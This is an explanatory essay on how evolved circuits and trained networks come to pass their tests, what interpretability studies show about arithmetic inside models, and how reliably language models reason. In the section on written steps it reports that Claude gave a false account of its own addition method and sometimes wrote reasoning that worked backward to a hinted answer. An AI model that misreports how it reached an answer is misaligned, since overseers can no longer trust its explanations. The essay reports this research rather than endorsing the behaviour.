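Evolved circuits can develop one kind of robustness without being specifically tested for it. Layzell reports that circuits in later generations tend to be relatively insensitive to changes in single configuration bits. These random changes, unlike large changes in temperature, occur in every generation of the search, and a circuit whose altered copies still work leaves more working descendants. Some hardware faults resemble these changes, so the circuits may tolerate those faults too, although Layzell notes that the benefit is limited.

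Another remedy is to resume the search when conditions change. Tech Briefs describes a simulation for NASA in which an AND gate evolved at 27 °C deteriorated when the temperature rose to 180 °C. A new search at the higher temperature found a circuit that came close to the right behaviour. This could suit equipment that can measure its own errors, but an unchecked machine cannot detect when it needs a new search.

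### An oscillator that picked up a computer

Bird and Layzell describe a search that went wrong in a different way. Layzell had built a board with electronic switches that let a computer connect ten transistors in almost any arrangement. The goal was an oscillator that repeated 25,000 times a second without the capacitor engineers normally use to set the timing.

Networks of transistors very rarely oscillate by chance, so when Layzell rewarded only oscillation in his first attempts, the search had no partial successes to improve. He therefore also rewarded a strong output signal, even if it was only noise. Of 20 runs, 10 produced true oscillators within 1% of the target frequency.

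Some of the other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, and the signals stayed steady enough during the two-millisecond measurement. The tracks of the printed circuit board served as an aerial, and a supposedly open switch provided the very sensitive input a receiver needs. In many of the circuits that failed to oscillate, the output voltage rose when someone put a hand near the board.

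The experiment was not meant to produce radios, and the ones it produced were not useful. Their output was weak and its frequency fluctuated rapidly. They succeeded because the test had two gaps. It rewarded any amplified signal, and it took place in a room where computers were always running.

The true oscillators also had hidden dependencies. Replacing their transistors with others of the same type changed the frequency by as much as 30%. Some stopped working when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Reloading the same configuration restored the oscillation whether the iron was on or off, but not if the computer set the switches in a different order. These circuits apparently depended on a starting condition, such as stored charge, that only the original order produced. In earlier experiments, circuits had used the oscilloscope that measured them as a path to zero volts,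 and stopped working when Layzell disconnected it.

Other oscillators scored well because of how their frequency was measured. A wave that repeats nine times a second looks like one that repeats once a second if it is measured only eight times a second. *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999), from Bell Labs, reports circuits that scored well this way, by running at a multiple of the target frequency. Their frequencies also depended on the temperature and the individual piece of silicon. The oscillator that Whitley and colleagues evolved produced the right number of pulses in one second, but the pulses were unevenly spaced because the score depended only on their number.

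### Logic gates from disordered materials

Researchers have also evolved logic gates in unusual hardware, unlike the oscillators and tone detectors, which are not logic machines. In *On Evolvable Hardware*, Gordon and Bentley mention NOR gates in which single electrons carry the signals. A NOR gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 0. They call these designs innovative but "not particularly useful" at that stage.

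Two later devices come close to the idea of a random circuit organised by selection. In 2015, Saurabh Bose and his colleagues at the University of Twente, in the Netherlands, used a disordered cluster of gold nanoparticles with electrodes around its edge. Two electrodes carried the inputs, another carried the output, and the rest applied adjustable control voltages. An evolutionary search changed only these voltages and left the particles where they had settled. With different voltages, the same cluster could act as any of the basic two-input logic gates, including exclusive-or.

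The nanoparticle cluster worked only within a few degrees of absolute zero, because heat disrupts the single-electron effects it relied on. In 2020, Tao Chen and his co-authors, from the same research group, used boron atoms scattered through silicon, with current hopping between atoms. They too found settings for all the basic gates, and reported gates working at up to room temperature. They also used the device to pick out small features in images of handwritten digits.

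These devices resemble the networks with random interiors and trained ends, because in both cases the search uses responses that a fixed, random interior already has. They also avoid the problem of untried inputs, because a two-input gate has only four input combinations to test.

But passing all four shows only that the gate works under the test conditions. The same voltages may give different outputs if the temperature changes or the material's charges shift. Each device also needs its own search, because the particles or atoms are arranged differently in each cluster. A complete truth table therefore guarantees much less for one of these gates than for an ordinary NAND gate, whose manufacturer also specifies the temperatures and voltages at which the table holds.

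### Constant conditions in trained networks

Selection can produce a machine that performs well under the conditions it tests, but the machine may depend on anything that stayed the same throughout. Even so, Thompson's circuit handled many tones it had not been exposed to, and other circuits in his final population worked in a region of the chip where none of them had been tested. Success under the original conditions doesn't show whether a machine depends on them.

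Most trained neural networks avoid the physical side of this problem because they run as software on digital chips, which are designed so that their gates behave as logic gates over a stated range of temperatures and voltages. Within that range, warming the processor by ten degrees doesn't change a network's weights or arithmetic. Anyone can copy the weights to another computer and get essentially the same answers, which was not true of Thompson's circuit. Networks that compute directly in analogue materials, such as the gold and boron devices, don't have this protection.

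Digital hardware does not protect against unfamiliar inputs. Some of Teney and colleagues' networks relied on the coloured bands beside the digits, much as Layzell's circuits relied on the computers in the room. A network can also depend on how people run it, as Zhechev and Walas found when they ran their adders for longer than in training.

Developers can also apply Thompson's remedy to neural networks, by varying the colours, wording or length of the problems during training so that a network relying on any one of them scores badly. This is easier to plan for a chip, because engineers know that temperature, supply voltage and differences between chips are likely to matter. Developers have no comparable list for the text that people might give a language model. Engineers can miss relevant conditions for circuits too, since nobody thought to vary whether a soldering iron was plugged in until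 an oscillator stopped working.

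## What trained networks do inside when they answer correctly

Thompson found out which cells of his circuit mattered by fixing their outputs one at a time. Researchers study trained networks in a similar way, but they can also record every number inside. They want to know whether training has produced a general procedure, which would be a reason to expect right answers on untried cases, or a collection of narrow rules, which may fail on cases that no one has tested.

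Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained networks compute their answers. Researchers look for regular patterns in the weights and record which units respond to which inputs. But a unit can respond to something without affecting the answer, so they also change parts of the network while it runs, for example by setting a unit's output to zero or replacing it with the value it had on another input. If their explanation of the network is right, they should be able to predict how the answer changes.

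### Adding by rotation

The clearest case of a general procedure comes from a very small network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest. Its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

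The finished network adds numbers the way a clock adds hours. Each hour on a clock face is a turn of 30 degrees, so 10 o'clock is at 300 degrees and three more hours are a turn of 90. The total, 390 degrees, is the same position as 30 degrees, or 1 o'clock. The network does this calculation with cosines and sines:

1. The embedding converts each number into the cosine and sine of its angle. For 10 these are 0.5 and −0.87, and for 3 they are 0 and 1.
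2. The middle of the network combines them using two formulas from trigonometry, cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y. Here the results are 0.87 and 0.5, the cosine and sine of 30 degrees.
3. The output layer gives every possible answer z the score cos(x + y − z), which equals cos(x + y) cos z + sin(x + y) sin z. The score is 1 for 1 o'clock, 0.87 for 12 and 2 o'clock, and −1 for 7 o'clock. The highest score wins.

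With 113 numbers on the circle, neighbours are only 3.2 degrees apart, so the closest wrong answer would score 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. The network widens this gap by running the calculation at five speeds of rotation, which place each number 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 places further round the circle than the number before it. The right answer scores 1 at every speed, or 5 in total. If all the speeds count equally, an answer that is too high by one scores about −2 in total.

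Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by altering the network's output. Removing any one of the five speeds made the error much larger. Removing everything except the five speeds reduced the error by 70%, so the rest of the output had been slightly harmful. They used the same alterations to follow what happened during training.

| Passes through the data | Error on training pairs | Error on other pairs | Inside the network |
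|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Falls quickly | Stays high | The network memorises answers and makes no use of the five speeds |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Stays low | Stays high | Rotation gradually takes over from the memorised answers |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Stays low | Drops suddenly | The memorised answers disappear |

The procedure had therefore been forming for thousands of passes before the test scores improved. Nanda and colleagues attribute the switch from memorised answers to rotation to weight decay, a setting that steadily shrinks all the weights during training. Rotation needs smaller weights than a memorised list to produce the same answers. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, their networks never switched.

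A very different kind of network can learn the same method. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) trained an image generator on pictures of numbers and found the same delayed improvement and the same trigonometric formulas. But the procedure is general only over a small range. The original network accepts only 12,769 pairs, few enough to test them all, and it cannot take the number 200 as an input.

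### One task, several procedures

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained many small transformers to add modulo 59 and found that the networks did not all use the same method. The researchers varied the strength of attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer combine information from different tokens in proportions that depend on the tokens. Networks with strong attention tended to use rotation, while those with weak attention tended to use a method the researchers named Pizza.

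Pizza also places the numbers on a circle, but then takes the midpoint of the two inputs. On a clock face, the midpoints of 12 and 1, of 11 and 2, and of 8 and 5 lie on one line through the centre, and each pair adds up to 1. Every other sum has its own line, so the network can find the answer from the line the midpoint falls on.

This fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 12 and 6 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 1 and 7, although the sums differ. With 59 numbers, no pair is exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs cause errors. When the researchers left one network a single circle, it got only 32.8% of sums right. With three circles, it got 91.4% right. The whole network, which combines the results from all its circles, was always right, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are not nearly opposite on another.

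Zhong and colleagues could use a network's width and the strength of its attention to predict fairly well whether it would use rotation or Pizza. But many of their networks used neither in a clear form. Only 34% of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in near-perfect circles, and at most 12% of those with two to four layers did. Some of the others used lines or three-dimensional curves, which the researchers left for later study. The test for a circle was strict, so some networks that failed it may have used something similar. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that a single abstract algorithm lies behind such differences. Either way, knowing a network's task and accuracy was not enough to identify its method.

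A procedure can also look like a patchwork if researchers analyse it in the wrong terms. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that networks that multiply modulo a prime number use a few clear rotations, as networks that add do. They had seemed to use almost every speed of rotation at once until researchers wrote each number as a power of some fixed number, which turns multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴. Adding the exponents gives 3⁶, which is 1, and 2 × 4 = 8 also leaves a remainder of 1.

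### Arithmetic in language models

Language models, which pick up arithmetic while learning to predict text, also show signs of a patchwork. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models on short problems such as 226 − 68, focusing on Meta's Llama 3 with eight billion weights. While the model worked on one problem, they replaced one component's activity with its activity on another problem, such as 21 + 17, and measured the effect on the answer. Keeping about 200 units in each later layer, or 1.5% of the layer's units, preserved most of the model's performance.

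Most of these units follow a simple rule. One is active on subtractions whose answer is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to features such as whether the first number is even. An automatic test matched 91% of the important units to at least one such rule.

Several rules can together give an answer that none of them gives alone. Suppose the problem is 226 − 68, and one rule favours numbers from 150 to 180, another favours numbers that end in 8, and a third favours numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158, the correct answer, satisfies all three.

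Nikankin and colleagues tested whether the model depends on these rules by switching off all the units for one kind of rule at a time. Accuracy on problems where the rule applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, more than on other problems. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 relevant units per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero at every stage of training they examined. They saw the rules build up gradually, with no sudden switch to a general method like the one in the small network.

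In a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, more units applied to the problems the model got wrong, but their combined push towards the right answer was slightly weaker. The mistakes therefore did not come from a lack of relevant rules. This makes them hard to predict without looking inside the model, since they can occur without long carries or large numbers.

Nikankin and colleagues chose the categories of rule themselves, so they could have overlooked a method that doesn't look simple to people, as happened with multiplication. Llama 3 also treats each number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it doesn't receive the separate digits that carrying depends on. Models that receive separate digits might learn arithmetic differently.

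Language models may also add by rotation. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark report that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, a circle stretched out into a spiral, and propose that the models add by rotating it. Nikankin and colleagues think that such periodic patterns are only part of the mechanism. The two accounts may be closer than they seem, because a rule about numbers that end in 8 is a rule about positions on a circle of ten. The small network also combined several partial scores, each of which alone gave some wrong answer nearly the same score as the right one. The method is reliable only if the combined scores always rank the right answer first, and in Llama 3 they sometimes don't.

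Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mixture in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. When the model adds 36 and 59 without writing any steps, one path through the network estimates the size of the sum while another works out the last digit. Combining the two gives the correct sum if the estimate is off by less than 5, because the sum is then the nearest number with the correct last digit. An estimate of 92 would lead to 95, but an estimate of 89 would lead to the wrong answer, 85.

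When asked how it got 95, the model describes the method taught in schools, including carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations people wrote, but had to learn to do them without such help. Asking the model how it adds therefore doesn't reveal the method it uses.

Training a network only on arithmetic can give a tidier result. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a small transformer to add six-digit numbers, worked out its method, and copied its weights into a new network. They then trained the new network mostly on subtraction, and it reused the copied parts for both addition and subtraction.

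### Fewer layers than steps

When people add numbers, they carry from one digit to the next, and many other problems also seem to require one step after another. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, often far fewer than the number of steps. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) studies how transformers can still get the right answer. An automaton is a machine with a fixed set of states, whose next state is determined by its current state and the input. A light switch is an automaton with the states "on" and "off" and the inputs "press" and "leave alone".

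Following 1,000 inputs one at a time gives the final state, but combining neighbouring inputs is faster. Two presses of the light switch, for example, are equivalent to none. Combining the inputs in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on, takes only ten rounds. Liu and colleagues proved that transformers can use a version of this method for any automaton, with the number of layers growing only logarithmically with the input's length. For many automata, a fixed number of layers is enough. One layer can handle the light switch by counting all the presses at once and checking whether the total is odd.

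Liu and colleagues call these methods shortcuts because they need fewer layers. Unlike the shortcuts discussed so far, the ones in their proofs are correct on every input of the length they are built for. In experiments, ordinary training found such methods for a wide variety of automata, but the learned versions did poorly on unfamiliar inputs, including sequences longer than those in training.

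In the light switch example, a network that has seen at most 40 presses may have learned which totals up to 40 are odd without learning anything about 41. A machine that flips its state at each press works for any number of presses. Liu and colleagues guided transformers to this step-by-step method by training them to write down each intermediate state.

### An inference with a hidden middle step

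Claude 3.5 Haiku can name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Anthropic found signs that it does this by combining two facts, rather than only recalling a memorised answer. A pattern of activity for Texas appears inside the model first and leads to a pattern for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas pattern with one for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. The state therefore works somewhat like a variable in algebra, since the model applies the same next step to whatever value is there.

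The model also handles some relations in a way that doesn't depend on the wording. Anthropic asked it for the opposite of "small" in several languages and found the same internal patterns for smallness and oppositeness each time. The proportion of patterns shared between languages was more than twice as large in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. A rule of logic needs this independence from wording because it has to apply to any statement of the right form.

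These results do not yet show that the model follows rules of logic. Both use familiar facts and words, and people who do well on a version of Wason's task about beer drinkers often fail it with letters and numbers. A stronger test would use invented names and longer chains of premises, and would measure how often changing a middle step changes the conclusion as it should. Anthropic also says that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and may introduce errors. In 2025, understanding the results for a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of work.

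Anthropic also found one way a correct inference can start from a false premise. By default, the model declines to answer questions about people. Recognising a name suppresses this refusal, even if the model has no other information about the person. When researchers switched on the "known answer" patterns for an unknown man called Michael Batkin, the model consistently answered that he played chess.

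### Do the written steps produce the answer?

A model's chain of thought would be the easiest place to look for its procedure, but the text only sometimes seems to reflect how the model reaches its answer. Anthropic found that when Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, the step it wrote about the square root of 64 matched activity inside the model. When Claude claimed to calculate the cosine of a large number, the researchers found no sign of any calculation. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and wrote steps that led to the hinted answer.

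Quanta Magazine reports that in 2025 Kambhampati's laboratory replaced a model's correct reasoning traces with incorrect or irrelevant ones without lowering its performance on a formal reasoning task. Even a model trained only on correct traces sometimes wrote an invalid one and then gave the right answer. In 2024, researchers at New York University showed that strings of dots could work in place of a readable chain of thought. Dots can't record intermediate results, so they can help only by giving the network room for more calculation that doesn't appear in the text.

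These experiments show that models can do without meaningful steps on some tasks, but not how often they do so on ordinary problems. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, tried to measure this one step at a time. They slightly changed the numbers in a step, stopped the model there, asked for its final answer, and measured how much its confidence in its original answer changed. They repeated the test with the numbers in all the earlier steps changed too, in case those steps were supporting the answer on their own. The score for each step is the average size of the two effects.

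Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if changing it shifts the model's confidence by at most half a percentage point on average (a score of 0.005 or less). On the MATH competition problems, decorative steps made up nearly 60% of the chain for Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of them were intermediate calculations.

This test can miss steps that matter later. Suppose a model multiplies 17 by 24 early in a long solution and uses the product ten steps later. If the researchers stop it right after the multiplication, it predicts the final answer poorly whether the product is right or wrong, so the step gets a low score.

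Zhao and colleagues partly answered this objection with a further experiment. Deleting the lowest-scoring half of the steps barely changed the model's accuracy, while deleting the highest-scoring steps quickly lowered it. They also retrained a smaller model, Nemotron3-Nano-30B, on 300 shortened chains. Its average chain on MATH fell from 732 tokens to 488, with accuracy unchanged at 88%. Many of the steps were therefore unnecessary for these problems.

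An unnecessary step can still be a useful check. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) found that five reasoning models wrote 41–52% of their tokens after first reaching their final answer, often to verify or rephrase it. Someone who adds up a bill twice and gets the same total has better grounds for trusting it. But a check helps only if the model acts on it. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, the researchers planted errors in the model's earlier steps. The model's text still contained a correct check, but the model did not use the check and gave a wrong answer. By adjusting the model's internal activity, the researchers could sometimes make it use such a check and correct the error.

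Written steps may also matter more on harder problems. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) argues that they should have little influence on easy problems, where the model hardly needs them. It also found that models were rarely committed to a wrong answer from the start, with this happening in 1–3% of wrong responses from models without special reasoning training and 12.4% of those from a model with it. What a model writes therefore usually affects whether it goes wrong, but the effect could come from a chance choice of words rather than a step in an argument.

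For some problems, the model needs the text it writes to reach the answer. If a task needs more sequential steps than the network has layers, and no parallel method like the one for the light switch is available, the model can't finish it in one pass. It has to write down intermediate results and read them back, as Kim and Suzuki's network did with parity.

All the researchers who spoke to Quanta Magazine accepted that negative results, especially from small open models, may not apply to the leading commercial ones. This objection is stronger against the experiments with replaced traces than against the step-by-step scores. Zhao and colleagues tested models with up to 1.1 trillion weights, and larger models generally had fewer decorative steps, though the trend was uneven. Pavel Izmailov, of New York University and Anthropic, doubts that training by reward encourages models to write faithful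 chains. When the reward depends only on the final answer, it does not directly favor faithful chains over unfaithful ones.

### When training favours a general procedure

The small networks' task suited a general procedure because one rule covers every pair of numbers and the network's parts can carry it out efficiently. The amount of data also mattered. Nanda and colleagues found that with enough training pairs, performance on new pairs improved along with performance on the training pairs, without a long delay. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that when networks train on a smaller share of the possible examples, grokking becomes slower and harder, especially for more complex formulas.

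Pressure against memorising mattered too. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) treats training as a competition between a circuit that memorises and one that generalises, with weight decay favouring the more efficient of the two. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) tries to get a similar effect by changing the network's architecture to remove some of the freedom that makes memorising possible.

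More training data helps only if it exposes the wrong procedures, and random sums did not expose them in Price and colleagues' networks. Nanda and colleagues trained their network on a random 30% of all possible input pairs, so no kind of case was likely to be missing. A language model's training text covers far less of its possible inputs, even for arithmetic. Sums are also a small part of what the model has to predict, so training probably puts only weak pressure on it to replace a set of rules that usually works with one that always works.

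Training by reward on many checkable problems could increase that pressure, because a nearly right answer earns no reward. Studies of arithmetic inside language models don't show whether it has, because they cover short sums in models that were not trained this way or that answered without writing out their reasoning. The most complete explanations are still of networks small enough that people can also test them on every possible input.

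## How reliably current language models reason

Nobody can yet explain the leading language models as fully as the small networks that do addition, so most evidence about how well they reason comes from marking their answers. Marking can measure the best a model can do or how often it fails, and the two can give very different results. If a model solves a certain problem in 80% of its attempts, the chance that at least one of five independent attempts succeeds (pass@5) is 99.97%, but the chance that all five succeed (pass^5) is only 33%. Pass@5 matters to someone who can recognise a right answer. Someone who gets a single answer and can't check it needs a model that succeeds much more often than 80% of the time.

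### Recent peaks in mathematics

At the International Mathematical Olympiad, school students attempt six problems, and markers read complete proofs. Models from Google and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores in 2025, and in July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced that their models had achieved perfect scores. According to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026), the companies received the problems after the students took the exam, and Xiaohongshu said that the organisers marked the solutions. Seven of the 666 students got full marks.

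Xiaohongshu said its staff were not allowed to choose among several solutions from the model, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026). But the companies did not publish enough detail for outsiders to compare how much computing the systems used or how many attempts they made. Six problems are also too few to establish an error rate, because a system that solved 90% of such problems would get a perfect score more than half the time.

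FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, is easier to mark because a program checks only the final answer. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of Tier 4, the hardest part. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims 98% for its current flagship. Epoch ran the two earlier tests. OpenAI funded the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions, but this does not seem to have helped GPT-5.4 Pro. The model solved 25% of those problems and 55% of the ones Epoch had withheld, though the difference was not statistically significant.

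The unit distance problem, which had no known answer to compare with, asks how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a square grid can have more than n such pairs, but only by a factor that grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. The mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. The model described an infinite family of arrangements with at least n^(1+ε) such pairs, where ε is a fixed number above zero.

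The blog Computational Complexity (2026) credits one person with running the model and two others with verifying the proof. Nine outside mathematicians then worked through it and published a shorter version. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) call part of the original argument "unnecessarily subtle" because it used many prime numbers where one is enough. In their worked example, ε is about 6 × 10^-38, but any fixed value above zero refutes the conjecture. They also report that the model produced the mathematics in one shot and that people then improved the presentation using Codex, another OpenAI system.

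*OpenAI Model's Proof of Erdős Unit Distance Problem* (2026) quotes Timothy Gowers, one of the nine, who wants to know why the most notable results from language models have tended to be examples or counterexamples. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, gives a partial explanation in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*. He thinks AI systems can explore unpromising territory for longer than mathematicians can without getting overwhelmed. A search for a counterexample also has to succeed only once, so a machine that often fails can still find one, as long as somebody can recognise it. Such a success therefore gives little indication of how often the machine fails.

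### Apple's puzzles

The best-known argument that reasoning models are unreliable comes from the Apple study. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, wanted to avoid published mathematics problems, because models may have met the answers in training. They chose four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules:

- In the Towers of Hanoi, the model moves a stack of disks between pegs.
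- In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers swap sides along a row with one empty space.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there.
- In Blocks World, the model rearranges stacks of blocks.

The researchers compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models on puzzles of different sizes. They analysed 25 answers from each model at each size, allowed Claude and DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens per answer, and used a simulator to check every move. On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary versions did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but on the largest ones the accuracy of both kinds fell to almost zero.

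As the puzzles grew, the reasoning models at first wrote longer chains of thought. They began to write shorter ones near the size at which their accuracy collapsed, although most had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the correct algorithm for the Towers of Hanoi or Checker Jumping made little difference.

The number of moves does not fully explain the failures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved the Towers of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the model had seen few large River Crossing puzzles in training. In the Towers of Hanoi with 10 disks, it made more than 100 correct moves before its first error, but with 12 disks it made fewer than 50. If it had made mistakes at the same rate on every move, the first error would have come at about the same point on average in both puzzles.

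### Objections to the puzzles

Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment he credits mostly to the AI model Claude Opus. He argued that the design of the tests caused the collapse. His most damaging point is that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, yet the simulator scored every answer to those puzzles as a failure. Those results should be thrown out, but the three-pair puzzle has a solution, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failure there still counts.

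Lawsen also argued that models ran out of room to write their answers. At about ten tokens a move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks but not for 13. However, most models collapsed before nine disks, and the solution for eight needs only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before the limit, and suggests that models stop writing before they reach it. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. Stopping early could explain unfinished lists of moves, but not a wrong move in a short River Crossing puzzle.

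He then asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 did this with "very high accuracy", though he admits he ran too few trials to be sure. The programs are evidence that the models knew the method. In the Apple study, models failed even when the researchers gave them the method. Both results fit a model that can state an algorithm but can't reliably carry it out over hundreds of written steps.

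That is a failure of reliability, though whether it is also a failure of reasoning depends partly on the definition of reasoning. People can often work around it. Ordinary software can run the program, and the much smaller model in Meyerson and colleagues' experiment made only about one error per thousand moves when it had to produce one move at a time.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that Apple's results were wrong and that "modern models starting with GPT-5.5 do not suffer from this issue". He may well be right, given how much models have improved at long problems. But the essay cites no rerun of the puzzles on these models, and Bubeck said that it would be interesting to revisit the results. The evidence for the original effect does not come from Apple alone, since Tal Linzen's laboratory had published similar findings.

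A rerun would be fairly easy, because a simulator marks the answers. The rerun would need to leave out the impossible puzzles and count wrong moves separately from unfinished answers. It would also need more than 25 attempts at each size to show high reliability, because a model that fails 11% of the time still has about a 5% chance of succeeding 25 times in a row.

### Trying the same task again

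A model can get the same score on two runs of a test while solving different problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro in which it solved six problems each time. It solved eight different problems across the two runs, so it must have solved four twice and four only once. The runs used different software, which may account for some of the difference.

In a larger experiment on FrontierMath, Epoch AI ran GPT-5 at its medium setting 32 times. The share of problems it had solved at least once grew more and more slowly and seemed likely to level off below 50%. Across all the models and runs Epoch had on file, 57% of the problems had been solved at least once. Epoch asked whether future gains would come from solving those problems more reliably or from solving new ones.

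Rabanser and colleagues tested the repeatability of 15 models on everyday tasks rather than Apple's puzzles. The models ranged from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so they included the generation Bubeck had in mind. The models worked as agents and attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. They also attempted 26 tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent serves customers of a simulated airline and can change bookings or issue refunds.

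Rabanser and colleagues ran each agent on every task five times, turning off random word choice where the settings allowed it. Even then, answers can vary because small rounding differences on a busy server can change the next token. All the models had low consistency, and many agents that could solve a task did not solve it every time. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to approach a task.

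### Changing the wording or the facts

Someone who understands a problem should still be able to solve it after an irrelevant change. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), several of the same Apple researchers turned school word problems into templates and changed the names and numbers. Scores generally fell when the numbers changed, even though the problems could be solved the same way. They fell by as much as 65% when the researchers added an irrelevant fact. For instance, when a problem described a few of the fruits someone had picked as smaller than average, some models subtracted those fruits from the total.

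Companies have since replaced those models, but newer ones are still sensitive to wording. Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o reword each task's instructions in five ways that kept the meaning, such as changing "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan". Many of the agents did worse with the reworded instructions. The size of the drop varied widely between models, and the latest ones generally showed modest improvements.

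The same agents coped much better with technical faults than with rephrased requests. The researchers made tools and connections fail with a probability of 20%, and in separate tests renamed fields and changed the format of dates and other data. Most models did nearly as well as before. Rabanser and colleagues find this odd, but warn that they tested only some of the faults an agent would meet in practice.

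New exam questions provide another test, since people and models can answer the same ones. Shojaee and colleagues compared results on the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. People did better on the 2025 exam, which suggests that it was easier, but the models did worse. One possible explanation is that the models' training data included the 2024 problems, so their scores on that exam overstated how well they could reason.

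Each of these studies measures only one kind of weakness. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) describes the research as fragmented and says earlier work generally examined failures case by case. Researchers therefore can't combine the results into a single error rate for reasoning. A model might handle irrelevant facts well but long puzzles badly, and a user's questions could contain any mixture of the two.

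### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

Running a model several times exposes mistakes that vary between runs, but not ones that repeat. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the two kinds separately. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question from models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family.

Error-incoherence is the share of a model's total error that comes from variance. The total error is bias² plus variance, where bias is the difference between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much its individual answers scatter around that average. With squared errors, a model that always picks the same wrong option scores 0, and one that gets a two-option question right in 21 of 30 runs scores 0.7. Because the score is a share of the error and not an error rate, a model can make fewer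 mistakes and still score higher.

Hägele and colleagues found that models' errors varied more when their reasoning was longer, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. This could be partly because models write more on harder questions, so the researchers also compared long and short answers to the same question. The longer answers were about as accurate, but their errors varied much more.

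Qwen3 models made fewer errors as they got larger, and they improved fastest on the hardest questions. Their remaining errors on easy questions became more consistent, while those on the hardest questions became more varied or changed little, though this second trend was noisy. Repeating a hard question can therefore be a useful check, because a wrong answer will often change. On easy questions, where people are least likely to check, the few remaining errors are more likely to recur, so a majority vote would not remove them.

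### Ability and reliability over time

Error rates on some mathematical tests have fallen as quickly as peak ability has risen. A model that scores 13% on FrontierMath Tier 4 may solve different problems each time, but a model whose true score is 98% must solve nearly all the same ones. This applies to hard problems with short answers that a program can check, which are the kind companies can most easily train models on by rewarding correct answers.

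Progress on agent tasks has been less even. Over the two years of model releases that Rabanser and colleagues covered, overall reliability improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and barely at all on GAIA. The reliability index is designed to be independent of accuracy, which rose considerably over the same period. Agents therefore fail less often than they used to, but their failures are not much easier to predict.

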